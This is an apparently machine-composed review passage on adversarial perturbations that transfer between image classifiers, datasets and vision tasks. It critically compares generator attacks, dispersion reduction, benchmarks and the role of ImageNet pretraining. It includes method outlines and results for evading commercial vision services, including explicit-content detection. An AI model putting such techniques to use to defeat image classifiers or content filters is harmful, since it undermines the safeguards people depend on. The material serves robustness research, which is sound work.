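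But CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, which may well include birds, cars and aircraft. An attacker who uses CLIP draws on far more data than ImageNet, so any gain over BIA could come from the extra data rather than from a better way of finding shared weaknesses.

### Surrogates trained without labels

*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) kept to ImageNet but replaced the surrogate. Its attack, dSVA, uses two vision transformers as surrogates, DINO and MAE, both trained on ImageNet pictures without labels. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and repeatedly updates its representation of each patch with information from the others. DINO was trained to recognise different views of the same picture, and MAE was trained to fill in missing patches. Wu and colleagues expected DINO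 to capture overall shape and MAE to capture local texture, so that a generator trained against both would disrupt more of what a target relies on.

For each patch, a transformer layer computes a "query", which determines which other patches it draws information from, and a "key", which determines how much other patches draw from it. dSVA lowers the cosine similarity of DINO's keys and MAE's queries, both from the second-to-last layer. It can also weight patches by the attention they receive in the transformer, much as BIA's attention module does.

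The table shows fooling rates at ε = 10. For each dataset, it lists the best result Wu and colleagues report for any version of dSVA and the best for any of three plain BIA generators. Each average in the last row comes from a single generator.

| Target | Best plain BIA | Best dSVA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 39.04% | 26.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.25% | 55.53% |
| STL-10 | 10.75% | 12.66% |
| SVHN | 12.79% | 12.88% |
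| Birds, cars and aircraft, average | 68.0% | 70.2% |

In these results, dSVA's average advantage over the best BIA generator (last row) is much smaller than the roughly 6% average improvement in cross-domain transfer that Wu and colleagues report. BIA with DenseNet-169 was stronger against all three ResNet-50 classifiers, while dSVA was stronger against most of the others. Wu and colleagues didn't test BIA with attention, whose 2022 result with DenseNet-169 corresponds to a success rate of about 77%, higher than dSVA's 70%.

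In their ImageNet experiments, attacking intermediate features did not always work better. When the surrogate was a transformer trained with labels, the 2019 method fooled VGG-16 on 92.75% of images, while plain BIA fooled it on only 52.93%. Against Swin-B, another transformer, the rates were 62.13% and 8.89%. The advantage of attacking a middle layer may therefore depend on the surrogate and on which of its features the attacker uses.

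### Single channels and extra tries

The paper *NAT* (Neuron Attack for Transferability) begins with a problem in earlier feature attacks. Generators trained with BIA or with Nakka and Salzmann's method add nearly the same circular pattern to every image. Nakka and Salzmann's generator hardly changes 424 of the 512 channels in the layer it attacks, and the channels it disrupts most all respond to circular textures.

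This suggests that the generators behave much like universal perturbations, and it fits poorly with the idea that BIA finds and erases each picture's important features. The resemblance to the tiled circles may not be a coincidence.

NAT trains a separate generator for each channel. Each generator maximises the squared distance between clean and altered activations in its channel alone, so different generators produce different textures. The researchers trained 512 generators against VGG-16 for 15 minutes each, then picked the 40 that best fooled a second ImageNet network, DenseNet-121. They trained those 40 on the full dataset and used the same ranking for every target.

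The table compares the average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft after one attempt per image. All the attacks use VGG-16 as the surrogate and ε = 10. Where two figures appear, the first comes from Yang and colleagues and the second from *NAT*.

| Attack | Year | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Poursaeed and colleagues | 2017 | 79.3% / 69.8% |
| 2019 method | 2019 | 69.9% / 70.7% |
| Nakka and Salzmann | 2021 | 49.9% / 50.1% |
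| BIA | 2022 | 51.1% / 50.9% |
| BIA with random normalisation | 2022 | 43.2% |
| BIA with attention | 2022 | 40.7% |
| FACL-Attack | 2024 | 44.1% |
| NAT, best-ranked generator | 2025 | 40.9% |

The main improvement, about 20 points, came with the move to intermediate features. *NAT* reports 40.94%, well below its 70.67% for the 2019 method but no better than BIA with attention, which the paper leaves out. NAT's ranking also relied on a second network. On this test, then, attacks with a single VGG-16 surrogate had made no measurable progress since 2022. The two results for Poursaeed and colleagues also show how much a baseline can depend on who trains it. In *NAT*'s version, the relativistic loss brought no benefit on unfamiliar datasets.

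NAT's gains were clearer on ImageNet, where its best-ranked generator fooled 16 convolutional networks on an average of 84.0% of images, compared with 71.5% for the best earlier generator tested. Both generators fooled seven transformers much less often, at 25.0% and 18.9% respectively.

NAT lowered accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft to 17.97% with ten tries per image and to 12.38% with 40. These figures aren't comparable with single-try results, because an attack counts as successful if any of the altered images fools the target. Extra tries can therefore make a weak attack look strong. If ten patterns each fooled a classifier on 20% of images, independently of one another, at least one would work on 89% of images.

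NAT's ten tries were far from independent. If each generator had succeeded as often as the first, independently of the others, about 0.01% of images would have been correctly labelled in all ten tries. The actual figure was almost 18%.

An attacker who wants to use only the successful image must see the target's answers, which BIA's rules forbid. The comparison also gives each older method only one try. A fair comparison would give BIA ten tries as well, using generators trained with different surrogates or with and without attention, and would also allow ten tries for a set of procedural patterns. The results do show that NAT's generators complement each other, which helps an attacker who can make several attempts.

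### How generators rank under one protocol

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tested seven generators on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 16, against eight ordinary networks and five defences. Nakka and Salzmann's 2021 generator had the highest average success rate, 75.07%. It was the only one of the six generators published after 2019 to beat the 2019 method, which averaged 69.64%. The next best, dSVA, averaged 58.52%, and the other four averaged between 43% and 52%.

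The result for dSVA is surprising because Wu and colleagues had presented it as especially good against transformers. In the benchmark, Nakka and Salzmann's generator beat it on three of the four transformers, in one case by 94.1% to 53.1%. Wu and colleagues hadn't compared the two. But the benchmark may underestimate dSVA. Wu and colleagues reported that it fooled ResNet-50 on 81.70% of images at ε = 10, while in the benchmark it fooled ResNet-50 on only 68.0%, even though the budget was larger (ε = 16). Different trained copies of the target models could explain part of the gap, since newer ResNet weights are harder to fool.

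Wang and colleagues don't name the surrogate model each generator was trained against. Some may have been trained against ResNet-50, which was also one of the targets, but leaving that target out doesn't change the order of the top three. The defences narrowed the gaps between methods. Against an adversarially trained network, the top three generators succeeded on 41% to 43% of images, barely more than the 40.0% for the fast gradient sign method, an early single-step attack.

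Reported progress has the same problem for attacks that build a separate perturbation for each image. Two later methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%, compared with 52.7% for the older VMI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers leave out strong earlier attacks or compare methods of different kinds. Later generator papers that leave out the BIA variants are another example.

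The benchmark can't show which generator transfers best to unfamiliar datasets, because all its images come from ImageNet. It also leaves out BIA, FACL-Attack, PDCL-Attack and NAT. For those attacks, the evidence still comes from papers whose authors each introduce a new method and choose the baselines.

### What the house numbers suggest about domain invariance

The damage these perturbations cause varies greatly with the kind of image, so they are not domain-invariant in a strong sense. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, plain BIA lowered accuracy by 85 points on one car classifier but by only 10 on SVHN and 8 on STL-10. The strongest single-surrogate generator that Zhang and colleagues tested on SVHN, BIA with random normalisation and DenseNet-169, still left accuracy at 81.54%.

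The attention module weakened the attack on SVHN with all four surrogates, although it is described as domain-agnostic. In repeated runs with VGG-16, accuracy on SVHN averaged 90.25% without attention and 91.86% with it, a difference several times the standard deviation. The module may help mainly when the target images show the kinds of object that ImageNet networks highlight, such as a bird or a car in front of a background. Plain BIA trained on birds left accuracy on SVHN at 91.67%, almost the same as plain BIA trained on ImageNet with VGG-16, so a much broader source dataset helped little there.

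Distance from ImageNet can't fully explain the results. STL-10's photographs come from ImageNet, yet its classifier lost only 8 points, while CIFAR-10's lost 36 with VGG-16 as the surrogate. The target classifiers also differ in architecture, image size and training. Digits may be hard to disguise at ε = 10 because they are simple shapes with strong contrast.

Later work has done little to resolve this. *FACL-Attack* and *NAT* report cross-domain results only for birds, cars and aircraft, where BIA already worked well. Wu and colleagues did test on SVHN, but their method, dSVA, beat the best BIA generator there by less than 0.1 points.

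A useful test would be to train a generator on SVHN's house numbers against one classifier, then use it to attack another SVHN classifier at the same perturbation budget. If the second classifier's accuracy collapsed, it would have weaknesses that ImageNet generators miss, which would be strong evidence against a set of perturbations that works in every domain. If its accuracy stayed high, the classifier would be hard to fool, and the ImageNet generators' weak result on SVHN would be little evidence about whether domains share weaknesses.

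## Do attacks transfer between different vision tasks?

Attacks often transfer between vision tasks when the perturbation budget is large, especially if the two networks have the same backbone, the part that turns pixels into features. With smaller budgets, transfer is usually weak and can fail even between networks that started from the same weights. Many experiments change the backbone or the dataset along with the task, so it is hard to tell how much the task itself matters.

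### What each task requires

A classifier gives the whole picture one label, while semantic segmentation labels every pixel. Object detection puts a labelled box around each object, and instance segmentation also traces its outline. Networks for all these tasks usually consist of a backbone that extracts features from the picture and a "head" that turns them into the required output.

Researchers score object detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which counts a predicted box as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box closely enough. For semantic segmentation they use mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area the two cover together, averaged over classes. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and a stronger attack lowers them more.

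An attack can fool a classifier by adding a little evidence for "tennis ball" all over a picture of a dog. A detector makes a separate decision about each region, and each region may contain too little of that evidence to change its label. The attack may also exploit quirks of the classifier's final layers, which a detector doesn't have. Detection depends on object boundaries too, and Wang and colleagues report that transfer in detection is closely tied to boundary information.

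Even an attack designed for detectors can fail. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied detectors that first propose regions and then classify each one. When they fooled a detector on its original proposals, it could still generate new proposals from the altered image and classify those correctly. They solved this by attacking about 3,000 proposals per image instead of 300, so that almost any likely box lay within a few pixels of one under attack.

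### Early tests between segmentation and detection

Xie and colleagues' attack assigns a wrong label to every pixel or proposal, then adjusts the image to make the network misclassify as many of them as possible. They built perturbations on two detectors (Faster R-CNN) and two segmentation networks (FCN) and tested each perturbation on all four. The table gives mAP for the detectors and mIoU for the segmentation networks. An asterisk marks a perturbation tested on the network it was built on.

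| Surrogate | Detector, ZFNet | Detector, VGG-16 | Segmentation, AlexNet | Segmentation, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.8 | 68.9 | 35.7 | 54.9 |
| Detector, ZFNet | 5.1* | 66.6 | 31.7 | 51.9 |
| Detector, VGG-16 | 55.0 | 7.2* | 34.5 | 43.1 |
| Segmentation, AlexNet | 55.6 | 68.6 | 4.0* | 54.1 |
| Segmentation, VGG-16 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 34.0 | 4.1* |

Attacks between the two VGG-16 networks lowered the target's score by about 12 points in either direction, even though the networks perform different tasks. Attacks between different backbones lowered it by at most 4 points, even when the task was the same. The task also made a difference. In a separate test, the perturbation from the VGG-16 segmentation network lowered the score of another VGG-16-based segmentation network from 70.7 to 45.2, about twice the loss across tasks.

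These perturbations typically changed pixels by less than one level on the 0 to 255 scale, because the attack stops once it has fooled the surrogate. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a larger perturbation budget could do.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2019) tested larger perturbations in *Regional Homogeneity*, presumably at their default of ε = 16. They attacked a segmentation network with an Xception-65 backbone and tested the resulting images on a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN detector, so both task and backbone changed. The fast gradient sign method reduced the detector's mAP from 69.2 to 43.1. Taking several steps with momentum reduced it to 41.6, and randomly resizing the image during the attack as well (DIM) reduced it to 36.2. Their own attack, which adds the same striped pattern to every image, reduced it to 31.6.

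Stripes may cause much of this damage even when they aren't made using a surrogate. On an adversarially trained classifier, Li and colleagues found that random stripes raised the error rate by 14.0 points, compared with 24.6 for their trained pattern. They didn't try random stripes on the detector.

### Cropping, rescaling and context

By contrast, Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, found that adversarial examples made by attacking ImageNet classifiers with three standard methods had no visible effect on two object detectors or an instance segmentation network. They argued that detectors in effect crop and resize each object, which destroys the perturbation.

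They illustrated this with a picture of a dog, which a ResNet-50 classifier labelled a tennis ball with 75.65% confidence after the attack. Cropping a single line of pixels reduced the confidence to 50.25%, and cropping slightly more brought back a dog label. Magnifying the picture or rotating it by one degree had the same effect. The attack still worked after a 50% increase in brightness, but not after a 100% increase.

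This is weak evidence about detection. Gurbaxani and Mishra show individual pictures and give no detector scores over a set of images. The tennis-ball image also failed to fool a VGG-16 classifier, even without cropping, so the attack may have transferred badly to any other network. The proposed mechanism doesn't quite fit the detectors either. Faster R-CNN crops features only after processing the whole picture, and RetinaNet, the other detector, doesn't crop proposals at all. Resizing the whole picture beforehand could still have weakened the perturbation.

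They also tested an image captioner. In one of their two examples, the attack changed the caption from a baseball player "throwing a baseball" to one "swinging a bat at a ball", although they described the captions before and after the attack as identical.

In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) found that attacks rarely transferred even within one task. They trained three segmentation networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Attacks on each network made its output resemble a picture of Hello Kitty, with at least 96% of pixels receiving the chosen label, but the other two networks almost never produced that picture. Attacks did transfer between classifiers with the same architecture.

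This targeted test was very demanding because the target model had to give thousands of pixels particular wrong labels. Xie and colleagues used an easier test, measuring any loss of accuracy, which partly explains why they found strong transfer between segmentation networks with the same backbone.

Xiao and colleagues also found that these attacks depend on context. When they cut two overlapping patches from an altered image and segmented each separately, the labels in the shared area disagreed, whereas on ordinary images they mostly agreed. Blurring the image also disrupted the attacks, but an attacker who planned for the blur could often overcome it. Sensitivity to rescaling therefore depends partly on how the attack is built, which may be why DIM's random resizing helped in the test by Li and colleagues.

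### Dispersion reduction

Attacking features instead of class scores may help attacks transfer between tasks, as it did between datasets. In *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) proposed making a middle layer's features as uniform as possible, much as lowering a photograph's contrast makes objects harder to recognise. In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) extended the tests to more detectors and to segmentation.

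Let f_k(x′) be the activations at layer k of the surrogate. The attack solves

minimise Std(f_k(x′)) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where Std is the standard deviation over all the activations in the layer. It works as follows:

1. Start with the original image, x.
2. Run the current image through the surrogate as far as layer k.
3. Compute the standard deviation of the activations and how each pixel affects it.
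4. Change the pixels in the direction that lowers it.
5. Move any pixel that has gone beyond the budget back to the limit, then return to step 2.

Dispersion reduction needs no labels and builds a separate perturbation for each image. It flattens the pattern of the features, whereas BIA, the generator described earlier, changes it. The main experiments used 100 rounds at ε = 16, with an ordinary ImageNet classifier as the surrogate.

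Lu and colleagues argue that this must hurt any later task. Suppose a layer produces n features, a = (a₁, …, a_n), and the score for the correct class is y_c = w_c · a, where w_c is a list of weights. One small step of size α against the gradient of the standard deviation changes the score by

Δy_c = −α Cov(w_c, a) / Std(a).

The published formula has a different constant, but the sign is the same. When a network recognises a class, its weights for that class tend to be large where the features are strong. This makes the covariance positive, so the score falls. The same reasoning applies to any other useful quantity computed from the features, such as a detector's evidence for an object.

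### Does flattening the features have to cause errors?

A lower score for the correct class doesn't guarantee a mistake, because the other scores change too. Suppose a picture of a dog produces the features (9, 2, 1), which average 4. The dog score uses weights (1, 0, 0), the cat score (0, 1, 0) and the sofa score (0, 1, 1). The table shows how the scores change as the attack pulls each feature towards the average.

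| Standard deviation left | Features | Dog | Cat | Sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (9, 2, 1) | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | (6.5, 3, 2.5) | 6.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 20% | (5, 3.6, 3.4) | 5 | 3.6 | 7 |

The sofa score overtakes the dog score once the standard deviation falls to about 40% of its original value, because the sofa weights have a larger sum. The cat score never overtakes the dog score, however flat the features become, because the weights for those two classes have the same sum. Later layers in some networks rescale each image's features to a fixed spread, which would undo a perfectly even flattening.

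The argument also assumes the attacker can move the features directly. In practice the attacker changes pixels, and each pixel affects many features. The features therefore don't move straight towards their average, and the correct score can even rise. For the attack to transfer, the target's features must also respond to the pixel changes as the surrogate's do. Lu and colleagues expect this because the early layers of many networks detect the same simple patterns.

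Their choice of a middle layer doesn't always fit that explanation. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, Jia and colleagues found that a middle layer worked best against both detectors they tested, leaving RetinaNet at 18.3 mAP, compared with 31.8 for a shallow layer and 34.0 for a deep one. With ResNet-152, the deep layer worked best against both, leaving RetinaNet at 20.5, compared with 29.5 for the middle layer.

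### How much better is it than ordinary attacks?

Lu and colleagues tested five detectors and two segmentation networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They treated each network's output on the clean image as correct, so the score without an attack is 100. The table shows the scores after attacks built on VGG-16. The PGD column shows the standard iterative attack on class scores, and the next column gives the best result among PGD, MI-FGSM, DIM and TI-DIM. All the attacks used 100 steps of the same size.

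| Target | Backbone | PGD | Best class-score attack | Dispersion reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, detection | DarkNet-53 | 18.7 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| RetinaNet, detection | ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| SSD, detection | MobileNet | 7.7 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, detection | ResNet-50 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Mask R-CNN, detection | ResNet-50 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| DeepLabv3, segmentation | ResNet-101 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 16.5 |
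| FCN, segmentation | ResNet-101 | 15.1 | 13.9 | 12.4 |

Dispersion reduction was usually the strongest attack, but ordinary attacks on class scores also transferred to every target. None of the targets has a VGG-16 backbone, so at ε = 16 these attacks transferred across both tasks and backbones. The number and size of the steps mattered a great deal. With 20 smaller steps, PGD left RetinaNet at 19.1 instead of 7.0. Dispersion reduction had a larger advantage with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, leaving Faster R-CNN at 4.5, compared with 6.8 for the best class-score attack.

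Lu and colleagues say in their introduction that dispersion reduction leaves detectors with 52% lower mAP than the best earlier attack. Their tables for two detection datasets, COCO and VOC, don't support that figure. The average mAP there is 12.8 under dispersion reduction and 16.7 under TI-DIM, so dispersion reduction's is 23% lower. But the TI-DIM average includes runs with only 20 steps. With equal numbers of steps, TI-DIM averages about 14.7, which reduces the difference to about 13%.

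They also attacked four Google Cloud Vision services, using 100 images for each. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, dispersion reduction left 23% of image labels unchanged, compared with 39% for DIM. Correct detection of explicit content fell to 35% with dispersion reduction and 57% with DIM, and correct word recognition fell to 4.1% and 16.1%, respectively. Object detection scores were closer, at 32.9 and 36.5 mAP. The attacker knew nothing about Google's models, so this is strong practical evidence of transfer between tasks. But DIM used only 20 steps, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

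The results show that an attacker can disrupt many tasks with one perturbation. But none of the tests includes random or procedural noise for comparison, so, as with the ChexNet experiment, we can't tell how much of the damage required a surrogate.

### Separating the task from the backbone

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) made a better controlled comparison in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. They fine-tuned 11 detection and instance segmentation networks on the same driving dataset and attacked each at ε = 16. The table shows the percentage of clean mAP that remained after attacks on two of the networks. An asterisk marks an attack on the surrogate itself.

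| Target | Task | Backbone | Surrogate: Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 (detection) | Surrogate: Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 (segmentation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | ResNet-50 | 1%* | 29% |
| RetinaNet | Detection | ResNet-50 | 8% | 25% |
| Mask R-CNN | Segmentation | ResNet-50 | 8% | 0%* |
| GCNet | Segmentation | ResNet-50 | 8% | 4% |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | ResNet-101 | 25% | 48% |
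| Mask R-CNN | Segmentation | ResNet-101 | 20% | 21% |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | Swin-T | 53% | 65% |
| Mask2Former | Segmentation | Swin-T | 45% | 46% |

Attacks made with the detector as the surrogate transferred to segmentation about as well as to detection. They left 8% of the original score on another ResNet-50 detector and on both ResNet-50 segmentation networks. On models with Swin-T, a transformer backbone, they left around half the score for either task. Attacks made with the segmentation network as the surrogate transferred better within the same task, leaving 4% of the score on another ResNet-50 segmentation network but 25% to 29% on ResNet-50 detectors.

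Attacks didn't always transfer well between networks that shared a backbone. An attack on the Swin-T segmentation network left the Swin-T detector with 70% of its score. The two tasks are unusually similar, since Mask R-CNN is essentially Faster R-CNN with an extra branch that outlines objects, so we can't assume the same pattern would hold between, say, segmentation and captioning.

Even when an attack caused errors in both networks, the errors often differed. An attack on Faster R-CNN made that network detect far more non-existent objects than Mask R-CNN did, particularly riders and motorcycles. Chen and colleagues used such differences to identify attacks, with near-perfect results for the best pairs of networks. They didn't test attacks designed to cause the same errors in both networks.

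Changing the architecture can almost eliminate transfer even when the task stays the same. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tested networks that compare two aerial images and label what has changed. On average, attacks succeeded on 88.11% of outputs from the surrogate network used to create them, but on only 4.43% of outputs from other networks. The highest rate between different networks was 26.59%, for a pair with the same encoder (backbone), and the rate in the opposite direction for that pair was 12.76%.

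In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) instead changed the task and kept the backbone's origin the same. They used CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder to match images with captions, and DenseCLIP, fine-tuned from the same CLIP weights, to detect objects. They tested both on COCO images at ε = 8. Recall is the percentage of images for which the top-ranked caption is correct.

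| Attack | Detection mAP | Retrieval recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 46.24% |
| PGD on CLIP | 20.3 | 0.1% |
| PGD on DenseCLIP | 0.0 | 42.08% |
| PGD on both at once | 0.0 | 39.1% |
| Dispersion amplification | 0.02 | 42.32% |
| First DenseCLIP, then CLIP | 5.1 | 0.24% |

Each attack almost completely disabled its own surrogate but lowered the other network's score by only 9% to 15%. A shared starting point was not enough for strong transfer, although fine-tuning had also changed the detector's weights. The difference from the detection results above may come partly from using a smaller budget and only 10 steps. Dispersion amplification, which spreads the features out instead of flattening them, transferred no better between the tasks.

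Attacking the detector and CLIP at once mostly damaged the detector. Liu and colleagues found that the two networks' gradients often pointed in different directions and that the detector's gradient dominated. They instead used 6 of the 8 levels of the budget on the detector first, then the remaining 2 on CLIP. This fooled both networks, but the attacker needed access to both, so it isn't transfer to an unknown task.

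A single perturbation can fool several networks even if they don't share a weakness. Xie and colleagues showed that adding together perturbations made for four different networks fools all four, even when each perturbation alone barely affects the other three networks.

### From retrieval to grounding and captioning

Networks that combine images and text perform tasks that differ more from each other than detection and segmentation do. In image-text retrieval, the network finds the caption that matches a picture, or the picture that matches a caption. In visual grounding, it finds the part of a picture that a phrase describes. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) tested whether universal attacks transfer between these tasks and captioning at ε = 12.

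Their full attack adds a universal perturbation to the image and, where the task includes text, also replaces a word. Because the word replacement makes it hard to judge the image perturbation alone, the table also includes ETU, an earlier universal attack that changes only the image. For retrieval, the figures are attack success rates when the network searches for a caption. For the other tasks, they are drops in score relative to the clean value. ALBEF and BLIP are vision-language models, like CLIP.

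| Surrogate | Target | ETU | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, retrieval | ALBEF, retrieval | 83% success | 92% success |
| CLIP, retrieval | ALBEF, retrieval | 13% success | 41% success |
| ALBEF, grounding | ALBEF, retrieval | 16% success | 47% success |
| ALBEF, retrieval | ALBEF, grounding | 11% fall | 38% fall |
| CLIP, retrieval | ALBEF, grounding | 5% fall | 36% fall |
| CLIP, retrieval | BLIP, captioning | 13% fall | 19% fall |

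Attacks look much weaker when transferred to grounding and captioning than against the original retrieval model, which Zhang, Bai and Huang attribute to differences in data, architecture and task. The results with retrieval as the target all use the same measure, so comparing them partly separates these factors. ETU's success fell from 83% to 13% when only the model changed, from ALBEF to CLIP, and to 16% when the model was still ALBEF but the attack was built on a grounding task and its dataset.

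Replacing a word accounts for much of the full attack's advantage. In attacks from CLIP to ALBEF retrieval, success fell from 41% to 20% when Zhang, Bai and Huang left the text unchanged. In captioning, which has no input text to alter, the full attack was only moderately better than ETU.

Transfer between tasks may be different when one network performs all of them. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes attacks that make unified vision-language models misidentify one kind of object as another. In its examples, the caption, the object's location, the label for the region and the detected object all change consistently. The paper attributes this to a representation of objects that the tasks share. That is plausible, since the tasks also share most of the network's weights, but it leaves open whether separately trained networks represent objects in ways that the same perturbation can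 exploit.

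## Could shared pretraining explain the transfer?

Shared pretraining probably explains much of the transfer from ImageNet networks to bird, car and aircraft classifiers, and it may explain the chest X-ray result too. Many networks for specialised data start as networks trained on ImageNet, so an attack that seems to cross domains may exploit features that both networks first learned from the same photographs. But shared pretraining doesn't guarantee transfer, and attacks sometimes transfer without it.

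### How a fine-tuned network inherits weaknesses

Researchers usually build a bird classifier from a network already trained on ImageNet. They replace its last layer with one that scores bird species, then continue training on bird photographs. This process, called fine-tuning, needs far fewer images than training from random weights.

Further training usually changes the early layers least, because they respond to edges, colours and simple textures, which are useful for almost any photograph. Researchers often also limit changes to the pretrained layers by training them more slowly. *Fine-Grained Object Classification via Self-Supervised Pose Alignment* (2022), for example, describes classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft whose backbones start from ImageNet weights and learn at a tenth of the rate of the other layers.

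Let g(x) be the features that the pretrained backbone computes for image x, and g′(x) the features after fine-tuning. A perturbation δ shifts them by

v = g(x + δ) − g(x) and v′ = g′(x + δ) − g′(x).

If fine-tuning hardly changes the backbone, v′ is close to v, so an attacker who can make v large can also disturb the fine-tuned network's features. Whether this causes an error depends on the new last layer. Suppose the attack changes three features from (5, 1, 2) to (1, 4, 2). This will change the answer of a bird classifier that compares the first two features, but not of one that relies on the third.

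Two networks share weights if one was built from the other or both were built from the same trained network. They share only pretraining data if they were trained separately on the same dataset, as VGG-19 and ResNet-50 were on ImageNet. Shared data is a looser connection, but it could still explain apparent transfer between domains, because attacks often transfer between separately trained ImageNet networks.

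### Where the X-ray model came from

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) started their X-ray network from ImageNet weights. They replaced the last layer with a single output for pneumonia and trained the whole network on 98,637 X-rays. They report one learning rate and mention no measures to preserve the early layers, so the inherited features may have changed considerably. They also standardised the X-rays using the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet photographs.

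*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* cites this network as ChexNet but doesn't specify how Naseer and colleagues obtained or initialised their copy. Their copy probably wasn't the single-output version, because the softmax probability is always 1 with only one class, so the relativistic loss would give the generator no training signal. Rajpurkar and colleagues also built a version with 14 outputs, one for each disease, which would have worked. If Naseer and colleagues followed the published training procedure, their surrogate began as an ImageNet classifier.

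Starting the surrogate from ImageNet weights weakens the experiment as evidence for a common adversarial space. It gives the attacker indirect access to the target's training data, because the surrogate may still contain features learned from those photographs. The attack could then work by disrupting those features, even if training on X-rays and training on photographs produce entirely different weaknesses. The attack is still a practical threat, since an attacker can use any surrogate that works.

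The results give some evidence against shared weights as the main cause. The ImageNet DenseNet-121 was the hardest of the three targets to fool, although it may have supplied ChexNet's starting weights. If shared weights were the main cause, it should have been especially easy to fool.

Part of the reason is that DenseNet-121 also resisted noise best. At ε = 32, the comics generator's margin over noise was largest on DenseNet-121, but the paintings and X-ray generators had their largest margins on VGG-19 at every budget. Shared pretraining data could still be the cause of the transfer, because all three targets were trained on ImageNet.

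### Where the bird, car and aircraft classifiers came from

Zhang and colleagues tested BIA on bird, car and aircraft classifiers trained with DCL, a method introduced in *Destruction and Construction Learning for Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2019). Neither the BIA paper nor the instructions for its code specify the classifiers' starting weights. The DCL instructions include a command for training "from scratch", but they contrast this with resuming from a saved DCL checkpoint, so the phrase may not mean starting from random weights.

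Several details suggest that these classifiers began with ImageNet weights. The DCL instructions recommend a library of pretrained models for additional backbones, and the BIA code by Zhang and colleagues requires the same library. DCL's training command includes a setting that appears to make the new classification layers learn ten times as fast as the backbone. The classifiers also standardise their inputs with ImageNet's mean and standard deviation. Finally, a ResNet-50 trained from random weights would be unlikely to reach the reported accuracy of 87.35% on the bird dataset, which has only 5,994 training photographs, about 30 per species.

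None of BIA's four surrogates has the same architecture as any of these targets, so surrogate and target probably share pretraining data but not weights. If so, the attack may transfer from one ImageNet network to another in the usual way and still work after the second network is fine-tuned on birds, which would not really be transfer between domains.

Zhang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as well as versions trained on birds, cars and aircraft, so their results allow a rough check. The table shows the share of each network's clean accuracy that each attack removed, calculated from their figures. All the attacks used VGG-16 as the surrogate and ε = 10. SSP builds a separate perturbation for each image by disrupting the surrogate's features.

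| Attack | What it targets | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Class scores | 39% | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| DIM | Class scores | 74% | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| 2019 method | Class scores | 51% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| SSP | Features | 65% | 29% | 39% | 40% |
| BIA | Features | 66% | 63% | 58% | 69% |
| BIA with attention | Features | 75% | 71% | 76% | 83% |

Plain BIA removed roughly two-thirds of the accuracy in all four cases. DIM did more damage than plain BIA to the ImageNet network but only about a third as much to the others. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, the 2019 method and BIA each removed 91% of the ImageNet network's accuracy, but the 2019 method removed only 33% to 43% of the others', while BIA removed 75% to 91%.

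We would expect this if fine-tuning replaces the final decision but keeps many of the middle-layer features that BIA disrupts. That would also explain why BIA improved on the 2019 method so much more for these classifiers than for ImageNet networks. SSP is a partial exception, since it also targets features but lost much of its strength. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the four networks classify different images, and the bird, car and aircraft pictures are larger. A bird classifier might also develop similar features without any ImageNet training.

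Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a generator trained on birds has the same problem in reverse. The surrogate was built with DCL and was probably pretrained on ImageNet, so the damage to ImageNet networks may simply reflect that pretraining. The attack lowered accuracy by 30 points on ImageNet, compared with 20 on CIFAR-100 and 6 on STL-10.

### Targets that probably started from scratch

The CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN classifiers came from a public collection of small models. Zhang and colleagues don't say how these models were initialised, but the starting weights were probably random, because the models standardise their inputs with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 instead of ImageNet's values, and most take images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

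Plain BIA still substantially reduced the accuracy of the two CIFAR classifiers. If those classifiers were trained from scratch, an attack can transfer without shared weights or pretraining data. The size of the pixel changes can't explain the result by itself, because PGD, with the same limit on pixel changes and VGG-16 as the surrogate, removed only 35% of the CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy, compared with 70% for BIA. A regular pattern made without a surrogate might still cause some of this loss.

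BIA's weak result on STL-10 fits the inheritance explanation, since the STL-10 classifier's images come from ImageNet but its weights probably don't. The classifier's architecture and image size could also explain the result.

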